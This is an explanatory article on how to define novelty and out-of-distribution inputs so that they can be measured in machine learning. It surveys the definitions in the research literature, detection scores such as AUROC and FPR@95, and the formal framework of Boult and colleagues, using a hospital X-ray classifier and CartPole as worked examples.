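# How to define novelty so that it can be measured in machine learning systems

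## Why the word "novel" needs an operational definition

In machine learning, an input is novel to a model when it differs, in some way that matters, from the data the model learned from. A model that works well on inputs resembling its training data may fail on novel ones, often with no outward sign. Researchers study novelty under the names novelty detection, anomaly detection, outlier detection, open-set recognition, and out-of-distribution detection. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) write that decades of work and thousands of papers on these subjects have not produced a consistent definition of novelty.

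The difficulty lies in the phrase "in some way that matters." An operational definition states the procedure for deciding whether a term applies. "Fever" loosely means that the patient is hot, but it can be defined operationally as a reading of 38 °C or more from a thermometer under the tongue. Two nurses who disagree about whether a patient is hot can then settle the matter with the thermometer, and a doctor who thinks 38 °C is too low can object to that specific threshold. An operational definition may still be a bad one, but it makes clear what somebody measured, so that others can repeat the measurement or dispute it.

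"Novel to this model" is not yet an operational definition, because it doesn't specify what the input is compared with (the reference), how similarity is measured, or how large a difference must be to count (the threshold). Changing any of these can change whether an input counts as novel.

Suppose that a hospital has trained a classifier to name the condition visible on a chest X-ray, using scans from its own machines only. Four inputs then arrive:

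- a scan from a new scanner, with different contrast and grain, of a patient with ordinary pneumonia, which the classifier knows;
- a scan from the old scanner of a patient whose disease was absent from the training data;
- a photograph of a cat, which somebody uploaded by mistake;
- a scan from the old scanner of a rare condition that was in the training data, in three scans out of a hundred thousand.

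These four cases are illustrations. They recur in later sections as something to reason about, and no statement about them reports a measurement.

Which of these images are novel depends on the definition. If the reference is the set of training images and similarity is measured by pixels, the new scanner's picture of pneumonia may well count as more novel than the old scanner's picture of an unknown disease. If the reference is the list of conditions in the training labels, the pneumonia is familiar and the unknown disease is novel. Whether the rare condition is novel depends on the threshold, since it would be familiar if one similar training example were enough but novel if ten were required. The cat's novelty depends on which training data is included. Engineers often build medical classifiers on top of a network that has already learned from millions of everyday photographs, including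 photographs of cats. If this hospital did so, the cat is novel relative to the X-rays but familiar relative to everything the network trained on.

Medical researchers face real versions of these cases. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) note that a system trained on one domain of images cannot be expected to perform accurately on another, and they want such images flagged before diagnosis. They had to divide the images to be flagged into three categories.

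### Three puzzles

Boult and colleagues open their paper with three questions that we cannot answer using an everyday notion of novelty. All three also apply to the hospital.

A change can be noticeable without affecting how well a system does its task. For example, the new scanner might print the manufacturer's logo in a corner of every image while the classifier's diagnoses stay exactly as good as before. A similarity measure that compares whole images will detect the logo, but one that compares images only by what they imply for the diagnosis will not. Neither measure is wrong, so someone has to decide whether such a change counts as novel.

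A change can harm performance even when the system cannot detect it. For example, a new infection might cause shadows on the lung identical to those of bacterial pneumonia. The classifier would answer "bacterial pneumonia" and be wrong every time, yet the images would contain nothing that the training images did not. This is novelty only if the reference consists of patients and their illnesses rather than images, and no detector that works from the images could find it.

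In the last puzzle, by contrast, the world stays the same, but a random sensor error produces an input unlike any before. For example, a row of dead detector elements puts a white stripe across the chest image of a patient whom the hospital scanned yesterday and who has not changed since. Boult and colleagues handle such cases by defining novelty separately for the world, the observations and the agent's internal state, in a formal framework which the next section describes. The puzzles show only that two careful people can agree on every fact about an input and still disagree about whether it is novel, because they have filled in the missing parts differently.

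### Anomaly, outlier, out-of-distribution, unknown class

The technical vocabulary should help, since each term began with a fairly definite setting. An outlier is a point that lies far from the rest of its data set. There is no clean reference set chosen beforehand, and the outlier may well be in the training data. The three scans of the rare condition could be outliers in this sense. Anomaly detection usually does start from a clean reference set of normal examples, and tests whether each new input departs from them. An input of unknown class is one whose correct label is not on the model's list, whatever the input looks like. This term belongs to open-set recognition, in which the system must either assign an input to one of its known classes or reject it. "Out-of-distribution" data come from a different source than the training data did, where a source is a probability distribution over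 possible inputs.

Researchers use the terms in overlapping ways. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, treats both open-set recognition and the comparison of a new example with a clean, unlabelled training set as out-of-distribution problems. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) call a test set out-of-distribution when it is sampled from a different distribution than the training data, but they also apply the term to individual inputs. They prefer the name "anomaly detection" for the task of predicting whether a single input is dissimilar to the training data, because many approaches to that task do not explicitly model the training distribution. They also note that no definition of out-of-distribution data is generally agreed, and that authors often leave theirs implicit.

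The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the task as detecting test samples from a distribution different from the training distribution, but says that what "distribution" refers to depends on the application. In classification it refers to meaning, so an input is out-of-distribution when it belongs to none of the known classes. For a game-playing agent not meant to transfer to another environment, it refers to the inputs themselves, so any change of environment counts. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses the first definition, which depends on the labels. Under that definition none of the scans from the hospital's new scanner are out-of-distribution, although all of them are under the definition based on inputs.

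The term's meaning has also changed over time. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined" and write that earlier work tried to detect new classes, while more recent work argues for detecting inputs on which the model will fail, including those whose appearance has changed but whose correct label has not. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) distinguishes appearance from meaning, and its scheme covers each of the hospital's four inputs.

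| Input | Looks like the training scans | Condition is among the training labels | Category in *Raising the Bar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | no | yes | shifted |
| Disease absent from training | yes | no | near out-of-distribution |
| Photograph of a cat | no | no | far out-of-distribution |
| Rare condition | yes | yes | in-distribution |

The word "novel" needs an operational definition because experimental results depend on how it is defined. Arora, Huang and He compared two families of detectors on 14 pairs of English data sets in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. One family relies on a classifier's confidence in its answer, the other on how probable a language model finds the text. The language-model family did consistently better when the new texts differed in background, such as style or domain, but worse when they differed in meaning. A researcher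 therefore can't say which family detects out-of-distribution text better without specifying the kind of difference.

### Farquhar and Gal's critique

Most of this literature defaults to the definition that Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call difference-in-distribution. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a formal version. A new data set with inputs drawn from P(X′) is out-of-distribution if P(X′) differs from P(X), the distribution of the training inputs.

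Farquhar and Gal object that the term, defined this way, is ambiguous, and that people could therefore believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. At the hospital, for example, an engineer might improve the classifier on scans from the new scanner and report better performance on out-of-distribution data, which is true by the definition. A colleague who reads the report might then conclude that the classifier copes better with diseases it was never trained on. The definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it requires only that the data differ in distribution from the training set, and both data sets do.

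The definition also doesn't allow for degrees of difference. Two distributions are either identical or different, and in practice they are hardly ever identical. The patients scanned in January may be slightly older than those scanned in June, or a technician may adjust the exposure. Strictly applied, the definition makes every month's scans out-of-distribution, so the label can't be used to decide when to raise an alarm. Nor does the definition distinguish between kinds of change, which is a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the established meaning of "out-of-distribution" but points out that the label does not determine what changed. It might be the starting conditions, the agent's sensors, the way the environment responds to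 actions, the reward, or several of these.

Farquhar and Gal replace the single definition with four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The names suggest what they mean. A transformed distribution is made by altering the original data, such as by blurring every training scan or lowering its contrast. A related distribution comes from a separate source that shares something with the original, such as a second hospital's scans. A complement distribution covers what the original leaves out, which here means everything that is not a chest X-ray, including the cat. A synthetic distribution is constructed artificially, such as by having a program generate images. Success on one type is weak evidence of success on another, so a classifier that tolerates blur may still handle cats badly.

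Farquhar and Gal then sort existing data sets, evaluations and techniques into this framework, and supply a template for stating the scope of the distribution shift that a piece of research considers. A statement of scope for the hospital's engineer might read: "tested on scans of adults from two other makes of scanner, with the same conditions as in training; not tested on conditions outside the training labels or on images other than chest X-rays." Those two lines would have prevented the colleague's mistake.

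### Why a single input cannot settle its origin

The four types are still types of distribution, but a hospital that wants an alarm has to judge scans one at a time. A distribution is a property of a source, and a single scan could have come from many sources. Where two sources overlap, it may be impossible to tell which one produced the scan.

Suppose we measure only the average brightness of each scan, on a scale where the old scanner's images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new scanner's images are brighter, with mean 1 and the same standard deviation, and both sets are normally distributed. At brightness x, the density under the new scanner (the probability per unit of brightness) is e^(x − 0.5) times the density under the old one, so the two densities are equal at brightness 0.5. If the machines produce equal numbers of scans, the best possible rule based on brightness alone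 is to answer "new" whenever x exceeds 0.5, and this rule is wrong 31% of the time.

Even a very bright scan can be more likely to have come from the old scanner than the new one. The old scanner produces a brightness of 3 or more about once in 740 scans, and at brightness 3 the new scanner's probability density is about twelve times the old scanner's. But if only one scan in a hundred comes from the new machine, the odds are still 99 to 12 in favour of the old one, and the probability that the scan came from the new scanner is about 11%. This probability depends on how common scans from the new machine are, which can't be determined from the scan alone.

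If 25 independent scans all come from one machine, with either machine equally likely, the same rule applied to their average brightness is wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Difference-in-distribution is therefore workable for a batch of data, and *Explanation Shift* applies it to a data set. Sinha and colleagues likewise find the language of distributional shift suited to quantities that describe a population, such as a model's average error.

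Researchers who want to judge single inputs commonly assume that the overlap is negligible. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a common assumption that the two distributions are sufficiently distinct in some feature space (a numerical description of the inputs), where they may overlap little or not at all. A theoretical paper, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), proves results under several conditions, including a similar one. It requires that, around any point the familiar source can produce, the average density of the novel source shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood around that point shrinks. The assumption is reasonable for cats and X-rays but probably false for two scanners in the same building.

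Another option is to specify both sources that could have produced the input. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio, which was twelve in the example above, as a principled method. The ratio captures all the information that one input carries about which of two sources produced it. But computing it requires specifying the second source, and an engineer worried about unforeseen inputs can only choose a stand-in.

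The engineer may also have wanted to know something other than an input's origin. The rare condition comes from the same hospital and scanner as the training data, so it is not novel by the standard definition. Yet Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may predict poorly on rare inputs because its finite training set held too few examples of them, even when the test and training distributions are identical. For single inputs, then, it makes more sense to ask how dissimilar the input is from a stated reference, or how far one can trust the model on it, than to ask where it came from.

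### Scores, thresholds and two ways of grading them

Nearly every method in the following sections answers such a question with a novelty score, a number that is higher for more novel inputs. The system declares an input novel if its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, and familiar otherwise. To evaluate a score, researchers collect inputs they have already decided to call familiar and others they have decided to call novel, then check how well the score separates the two groups.

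Suppose twenty familiar scans receive the scores 1 through 20, and five novel scans receive the scores in this table.

| Score of the novel scan | Familiar scans with a lower score | Decision at a threshold of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12 | accepted |
| 17.5 | 17 | accepted |
| 19.5 | 19 | declared novel |
| 25 | 20 | declared novel |
| 30 | 20 | declared novel |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Five novel and twenty familiar scans make 100 pairs. The novel scans score higher than 12, 17, 19, 20 and 20 of the familiar ones, which is 88 pairs in total, so the AUROC is 0.88. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged as the threshold moves, and the area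 under it equals the fraction of pairs in which the novel input scores higher. The AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the last novel scan's score from 30 to 3,000 would not change it.

FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Here, accepting nineteen of the twenty familiar scans puts the threshold at 19. Two of the five novel scans fall below it, so FPR@95 is 40%. The abbreviation means "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", which confuses people because "positive" here means "familiar". Some papers reverse the convention and use FPR@95 for the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as novel.

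The two figures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In the brightness example, using brightness itself as the novelty score gives an AUROC of 0.76, which sounds respectable. But a threshold of 1.645, which accepts 95% of the old scanner's images, also accepts 74% of the new scanner's. A detector that misses about three in four novel scans is of little use to a hospital, and no other score computed from brightness alone would do better.

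Both figures also depend on which inputs the tester puts in each pool. Two testers may use the same score on the same classifier and report very different AUROCs if one fills the novel pool with cats and the other with scans from a new machine, because each has built a different definition of "novel" into the test.

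## Writing the definition: reference, similarity and threshold

Testers can see where their definitions differ if they write them down. Farquhar and Gal's template states only the scope of a study, whereas the framework of Boult and colleagues also specifies how to decide whether a single input is novel. To define novelty for a given task, a tester fills in every entry in the framework, and changing any entry produces a different definition. Boult and colleagues therefore write of "theories" of novelty, and point out that every task has infinitely many.

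### The entries on the form

A world state, w, is a list of numbers describing the parts of the world relevant to the task. At the hospital, it might include the patient's illness, age and posture. The perceptual operator, P, turns a world state into an observation, x = P(w). In this example, P is the scanner and the software that crops and scales its images. Two world states that differ only in what P leaves out produce the same observation. Everything in P counts as external to the agent, which has access to the world only through P.

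The agent has an internal state, s, and a recognition function, f. The function takes the observation and the current state and returns a new state and an action. A classifier's only action is to output its answer. N is the set of internal states, if any, that represent the observation as novel. It is empty for a classifier that can only choose among known labels.

The reference is the agent's experience, E, a record of every world state the agent has met so far. This record is kept outside the agent's memory, so it stays complete even if the agent forgets everything it meets.

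The definition measures similarity with two task-dependent dissimilarity functions, D_w for world states and D_o for observations. Each takes a pair and returns a number that is zero or more. Two distinct things can have zero dissimilarity if their difference is irrelevant to the task, as with two scans that differ only in the manufacturer's logo. The functions need not behave like geometric distances, so the dissimilarity from a to b may differ from that from b to a. Each function also needs a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, which is the largest dissimilarity at which two things still count as the same for the task. A later section covers how to choose the thresholds.

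The last entry is regret, which measures how much worse the agent did than it would have done with the best available action. If ℓ(w, a) is the loss from taking action a in world state w, and a* is the best action, the regret is ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*). Regret can be computed only once the consequences are known, so it can't help anyone recognise a novel input on arrival, but it can be used afterwards to identify which novelties did avoidable harm.

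### Novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent

Let w′ be a new world state and x′ = P(w′) the observation it produces. Boult and colleagues define three primary types of novelty:

- world novelty: min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, where the minimum runs over every w in E;
- observation novelty: min D_o(w, w′) > δ_o, where the minimum runs over the same E, but D_o compares the world states only after P has turned them into observations;
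- agent novelty: f(x′) falls in N.

A world state is a world novelty if it differs from every state in the agent's experience by more than the threshold. An observation novelty meets the same test, applied to the scanner's output instead of the world state. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent fails to match to anything it knows, or flags as new. If the agent classifies a scan of a new disease as bacterial pneumonia, the scan is not an agent novelty, because the definition excludes inputs that the agent maps to a wrong state.

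The first two formulas use the smallest dissimilarity, so one close precedent is enough to make a case familiar, and the hospital's rare condition counts as familiar. Someone who wants to require ten close precedents can use the tenth-smallest dissimilarity instead.

In general, only an evaluator with complete knowledge of the world and of E can establish that something is a world novelty. Observation novelty also depends on the equipment, so a scene the agent has already viewed can become novel when P changes.

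The three types can occur in any combination, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations.

| World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | unanimous |
| yes | yes | no | ignored |
| yes | no | yes | imperceptible |
| yes | no | no | imperceptible and ignored |
| no | yes | yes | faux |
| no | yes | no | faux and ignored |
| no | no | yes | faux |
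| no | no | no | no novelty |

The new infection whose shadows match those of bacterial pneumonia is an imperceptible novelty. The white stripe from dead detector elements is a faux novelty, because the patient has not changed.

Regret defines two more types of novelty. A managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret. A nuisance novelty is one for which regret judged from the world differs greatly from regret judged from the observations. The new infection is a nuisance novelty as well as an imperceptible one. Its world regret is high because a doctor who knew the true illness would have treated it differently, but its observation regret is zero because no classifier working from the images could have done better. Missing such a case is not evidence of a poor detector, and Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to keep these cases out of a test or allow for them in the scoring.

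### A worked example: CartPole

CartPole is a standard practice problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep an upright pole on it from falling. Boult and colleagues fill in their form for it. The world state includes gravity (9.8), the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the strength of a push (10), and any steady horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). It also includes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. P passes only these last four to the agent, so the agent cannot observe gravity or the strength of its own push.

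D_o is harder to choose. The ordinary geometric distance between two lists of numbers depends on the units, since recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every difference in length by a hundred. It would also make the same world look different whenever the pole started at another angle. Boult and colleagues instead compare how the two worlds behave. They run an agent that acts optimally in the familiar world in the new world, and record each observed state. From each of these states, they apply the agent's chosen push under the physics of both worlds and square the difference between the two resulting observations. D_o is the average of these squares, so it is zero when the world is the same and only the starting angle differs. It amounts to the prediction error of an agent that learned in the familiar world and then moved to the new one.

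Regret in CartPole is computed from a loss that is 1 when the cart or pole goes past its limit (12° either way for the pole) and 0 otherwise. The agent in the experiment looks one step ahead by simulating both pushes with its stored values for gravity, push strength and so on, then picks the push that should leave the pole closer to upright. It is non-adaptive, meaning these values never change, even when they are wrong.

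As intended, the dissimilarity grew as the true push strength or horizontal force moved further from the agent's stored value. But the agent performed just as well with the wrong gravity, pole length or push strength, unless a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past its limit. An unexpected horizontal force reduced performance, and a larger force reduced it more.

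Boult and colleagues call the first result surprising. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Suppose the pole leans 2 units to the right, gravity will add 1 more, and a push changes the lean by 3. Pushing the cart right moves it back under the pole, so the lean becomes 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, while pushing the cart left makes the lean 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

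| World | Lean after a push right | Lean after a push left | Better push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 6 | right |
| Gravity adds 2 instead of 1 | 1 | 7 | right |
| A push changes the lean by 5 instead of 3 | −2 | 8 | right |
| A steady force on the cart takes 4 off the lean | −4 | 2 | left |

An agent that assumes the familiar values mispredicts the lean in all three changed worlds. But it only has to rank two pushes correctly, and the ranking changes only in the last row. Boult and colleagues likewise say that the horizontal force does harm because it directly affects which action the agent should choose.

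Moderate changes to gravity are therefore managed novelties. The horizontal force causes regret, which an agent could reduce by updating its stored values. A dissimilarity score alone would not distinguish the two cases, so a definition meant to predict failure must also include regret.

Regret, however, measures only avoidable loss. If the horizontal force exceeds the push strength of 10, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The best available action does no better than the agent's own, so the regret is zero and the novelty counts as managed, although the agent has failed completely. Anyone who also cares about unavoidable loss has to report performance alongside regret.

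### Can a list of possible changes define novelty?

We can use a definition of this form to test whether something is novel, but not to produce something novel. Boult and colleagues call such definitions implicit and compare them to the equation of a shape. We can use x² + y² = 1 to check whether a point lies on the circle without having a procedure for drawing it.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, characterises novelty by the changes that would produce it. He describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that alter them, and the constraints they obey. A novelty is a transformation of some element of this description. For an underwater vehicle, a current might reverse, a new species of predator might appear, turning might become slower, or a chemical reaction might start at a different temperature.

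The constructive approach suits experiments. Langley wants simulators that read a description of the environment from a file, so that a researcher can introduce one kind of change at a time and compare the results. He proposes testing the hypothesis that agents will recover more easily from new categories and attributes than from changes in how things interact or what the agent can do. His scheme also covers the nine kinds of novelty listed by SAIL-ON, a research programme on novelty run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

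Boult and colleagues contend that any constructive theory of novelty must be incomplete. If a theory starts from defined worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them, the worlds it can reach form, by definition, a closed world. Novelty is supposed to include changes that nobody thought of, and those transformations will not include them.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a closed list can still cover endlessly many cases, as "add a species" does for predators. Implicit theories also have the same limit, since somebody must decide beforehand which quantities the world state contains. The agent in CartPole did not know about the horizontal force, but the researchers had already included it in the world state, with a normal value of zero. If they had left it out, D_w could not have registered it.

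An implicit definition can be turned into a constructive one wherever observations have a fixed digital format. For example, there are about 10^24,082 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. In principle, a program could generate them all, apply the implicit test to each, and keep those that pass. The resulting list would contain everything the implicit definition includes. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, note more generally that if the set of known strings of symbols is finite, the set of all other strings is computably enumerable, which means that a program can list it. Such a list would be useless in practice, but it shows that being constructive doesn't make a theory incomplete. Implicit and constructive theories are both incomplete because they fix a description of the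 world.

The argument still holds, but only for observations. Anyone can compare the next state an agent predicted with the state that followed, without knowing what caused the difference. D_o can therefore reflect a cause that nobody has listed, provided the cause affects the observations.

Langley also has a reason to want a theory with limits. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022), he argues that learning from few examples depends on restricting the models the learner considers, and that with stronger restrictions the learner generally needs fewer examples. Some researchers have taken "open-world" to mean that the problem must be entirely unconstrained, but he writes that this "does not follow and it is unrealistic." The two approaches can also work together, and Boult and colleagues accept that a constructive model can be consistent with their definition. A tester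 can use Langley's transformations to generate cases, and a dissimilarity function with a threshold to judge inputs that the transformations did not produce.

### Nearest class, context and memory

Bing Liu's group completes the form differently, for agents that go on learning after deployment. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), Liu, Robertson and colleagues take the training data, sorted by class, as the reference. They score a new input against each class separately, and its novelty score is the lowest of these:

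μ(x, D) = min{ μ(x, D₁), …, μ(x, D_k) }

Here D₁ to D_k are the training examples of the k known classes, and the input is novel if the score reaches a threshold γ. Suppose a network reduces each scan to one number, which has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for healthy patients, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 for patients with pneumonia. Let μ be the distance from the class average, measured in that class's standard deviations. A scan at 5 is 3 standard deviations from the healthy class and 1.5 from pneumonia, so its score is the smaller distance, 1.5. A scan at 15 is 13 from the healthy class and 3.5 from pneumonia, so it scores 3.5. If γ is 3, only the scan at 15 is novel.

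The formula resembles the one for observation novelty, but it measures similarity using the internal numbers of the agent's network. Two networks that learned from the same scans can therefore give different results for whether a scan is novel. Liu and colleagues accept this and call novelty an agent-specific concept.

A novel input can belong to an existing class. If the "animal" class in the training data contains only dogs and chickens, a tiger is novel, but someone may reasonably add it to that class. An input can also be extreme without being novel. A chief executive's salary is an outlier within a company, but people already know that such salaries exist.

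In *AI Autonomy* (2022), Liu, Mazumder and colleagues distinguish absolute from contextual novelty. Something is absolutely novel if the agent has never seen anything like it, such as the first tiger it meets. It is contextually novel if the agent knows both the thing and the setting, but the probability P(x|Q) of meeting thing x in setting Q is very low, as with a deer in a crowded city street. At the hospital, a scan showing emphysema, a lung disease found mostly in older smokers, might arrive from the children's ward. The image alone would pass the nearest-class test, so a definition meant to cover such cases needs a reference that records where each scan came from. The group's earlier 2021 paper describes the same low-probability situation but calls it surprise, and says that something seen before is not novel.

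All these definitions treat the past as fixed, whether or not the agent remembers any of it. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) instead uses what the agent can recall or work out as the reference. Something the agent has met and forgotten is therefore novel again, while something it has never met is familiar if the agent can derive it from what it knows. The paper's test environment is a modified version of Minecraft in which planks and sticks combine to make a tap for drawing rubber from trees. An agent that knows the crafting rules could work out the tap before seeing one.

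On both points, the verdict can be the opposite of the one E gives. The reference used by Muhammad and colleagues is closer to what "new to me" means for a person, but it is harder to measure. They count something as novel in practice if the agent could derive it in principle but would take too long, so a faster computer could change the verdict. Their agent stores facts as logical statements and has explicit rules of proof, which gives "derive" a definite meaning. Researchers have no comparable list of what a neural network can derive, but they can inspect E directly if they have the training data.

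### Novelty relative to a set of hypotheses

Prijatelj and colleagues simplify the form of the definition and then change what the reference contains. They replace the separate spaces for world, observation and agent with one general space, with a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. A researcher can use as many copies of this space as the problem needs. The simplest definition of novelty within it is an indicator function that returns 1 for events in the known set and 0 for all others, which count as novel.

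The known set can consist of hypotheses about what is producing the observations, instead of past observations. Data are then novel when they rule out every hypothesis in the set. Suppose the only hypotheses are that a source will emit 0011 or that it will emit 0101, and it emits 0110. The first symbol fits both hypotheses, the second rules out 0011, and the third rules out 0101. Three symbols are therefore enough to show that this string is novel, whereas confirming that a string is one of the known ones would require reading all four.

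Random processes rarely make any outcome impossible, so the test has to allow for chance. Suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 90% of the time, and 100 tosses give 20 heads. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal belief in each will favour 60% by more than 10^44 to one, although such a coin would practically never give so few heads. The learner can only divide its belief among the hypotheses it has, so if none of them is true, it becomes nearly certain of whichever fits the data best, even if it fits poorly.

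Prijatelj and colleagues therefore also check whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data at all. They use relative entropy to compare the observed frequencies with those each hypothesis predicts. Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits per toss needed to encode the data with a code designed for that hypothesis. It is 0.48 bits for the 60% coin and 1.97 bits for the 90% coin. If the researcher accepts at most 0.3 bits, both hypotheses fail and the data count as novel.

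The check needs enough data. After a single toss that lands tails, the observed frequency of heads is 0% and the gaps are 1.32 and 3.32 bits, so both hypotheses would fail because of one ordinary toss. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore require a warm-up period before relying on the comparison, which makes the method better suited to a series of scans than to a single one.

When novelty is measured against a set of hypotheses, an input unlike any earlier one can still be familiar. If one hypothesis is that pneumonia can cast a shadow anywhere in either lung, a shadow in a place where no training scan had one is not novel. Scans that are unremarkable individually can also be novel together, as when forty cases of pneumonia arrive in a day and every hypothesis allows for about five. The proofs for random processes cover only a finite, fixed set of hypotheses. They show how to detect that the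 set is inadequate, but not how to find a better hypothesis.

### The four X-ray cases under two references

The hospital can now fill in Boult and colleagues' form. The task is to name the condition in a scan or refer the scan to a radiologist. The world state is the subject of the image and its condition. P is the scanner and its software. D_w is 0 when two subjects have the same condition and 1 otherwise, and δ_w is 0.5. Being a cat counts as a separate condition. D_o measures the difference between images, scaled so that two ordinary scans of the same condition differ by about 1, and δ_o is 3. The classifier always answers with a known label and never refers a scan, so N is empty and the classifier ignores every novelty.

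Let E first contain only the hospital's own labelled scans. The dissimilarities below are invented.

| Input | Smallest D_w | Smallest D_o | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, ordinary pneumonia | 0 | 5 | faux and ignored |
| Disease absent from training | 1 | 2 | imperceptible and ignored |
| Photograph of a cat | 1 | 40 | ignored |
| Rare condition | 0 | 1 | no novelty |

Now let E contain everything the network learned from. Suppose the network learned from everyday photographs and a public collection of unlabelled chest X-rays before it learned from the hospital's scans. The collection covers many makes of scanner and includes patients with the disease that was missing from the hospital's data. All the other entries stay the same.

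| Input | Smallest D_w | Smallest D_o | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, ordinary pneumonia | 0 | 1 | no novelty |
| Disease absent from the hospital's scans | 0 | 1 | no novelty |
| Photograph of a cat | 0 | 2 | no novelty |
| Rare condition | 0 | 1 | no novelty |

Three verdicts have changed, all in the same direction, because adding items to E can never raise the smallest dissimilarity. If the dissimilarity functions and thresholds stay fixed, a developer who counts more data as experience will therefore never report more novelty.

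Using the larger reference doesn't change the classifier's answers. It has no label for the missing disease or for the cat, so it gets both wrong, and referring them to a radiologist would have been better. The regret is therefore the same under either reference. The larger reference is right for testing whether the network has ever processed such an image. But a hospital deciding when to call a radiologist needs to know whether the classifier has learned a label for what the image shows, and for that purpose E should contain only the labelled scans.

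## Deciding which differences should count

After choosing a reference, a hospital still has to choose dissimilarity functions, which determine which differences from the training scans count. Researchers usually try to detect one of three kinds of input: those from new categories, those from any changed source, or those on which the model errs. A detector that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

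### Meaning and appearance

Much of the debate depends on the distinction between semantic shift and covariate shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the distinction by treating an image x as a function of its semantic content s and its covariate content c, so that x = f(s, c). The label depends only on the semantic content, so y = g(s). At the hospital, s is the condition of the patient's chest, and c is the contrast, the grain and everything else about how the picture looks. In a semantic shift, both s and the correct label lie outside the range found in training. In a covariate shift, only c lies outside that range, and the correct label is still one the model can assign.

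Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as the case where the new data have no labels in common with the training data, and covariate shift as the case where P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Under covariate shift, a given image still indicates each disease with the same probability as before, but images of that kind appear more or less often.

Which content counts as semantic depends on the labels, not just the images. Long and colleagues count beaches and snow as semantic because their photographs are labelled for them, although in another data set they might be background. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier that is trained to tell dogs from vehicles and then receives a cat. If its labels mean "dog" and "vehicle", the cat is a semantic shift. But the classifier may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case the cat is an unfamiliar-looking animal for which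 a correct label exists. Someone therefore has to decide how general the labels are before classifying the shift.

### The case for new categories and for any change of source

New categories are the easiest target to justify because the model has no correct label for them, so any label it gives is wrong. Yang and colleagues add that developers may want to find new categories so they can collect data about them and teach them to the model. Most work on out-of-distribution detection targets new categories, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

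Some researchers also include covariate shift, arguing that it usually lowers a model's performance significantly, so a system should identify and reject the affected inputs. Including any change of source is also practical because an engineer can look for one without knowing any correct labels. The hospital would learn about a new scanner before anyone had checked a diagnosis.

However, a good model still works when its inputs change in appearance in many ways. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave them to a network trained on the ordinary versions.

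| Brightness factor | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

If every change of source counts as novel, a monitor should reject all the images at factor 2, even though the network gets four-fifths of them right. Counting only large changes requires a threshold, and there is no obvious place to set one for these images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with detectors that rely on a classifier's own predictions. Designers build image networks to give the same answer when appearance changes, for example when an object moves across the picture. The better they succeed, the less the predictions reveal about such changes. Li and colleagues also think many users would rather have a correct answer on images from another hospital than a warning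 that the images are different.

As a compromise, the survey proposes detecting inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize." The developer can then exclude from detection the changes that the model is supposed to handle. The hospital could choose to accept images from new scanners and reject photographs of cats. But the word "cannot" makes the definition depend partly on the model's actual performance.

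### Model error as the target

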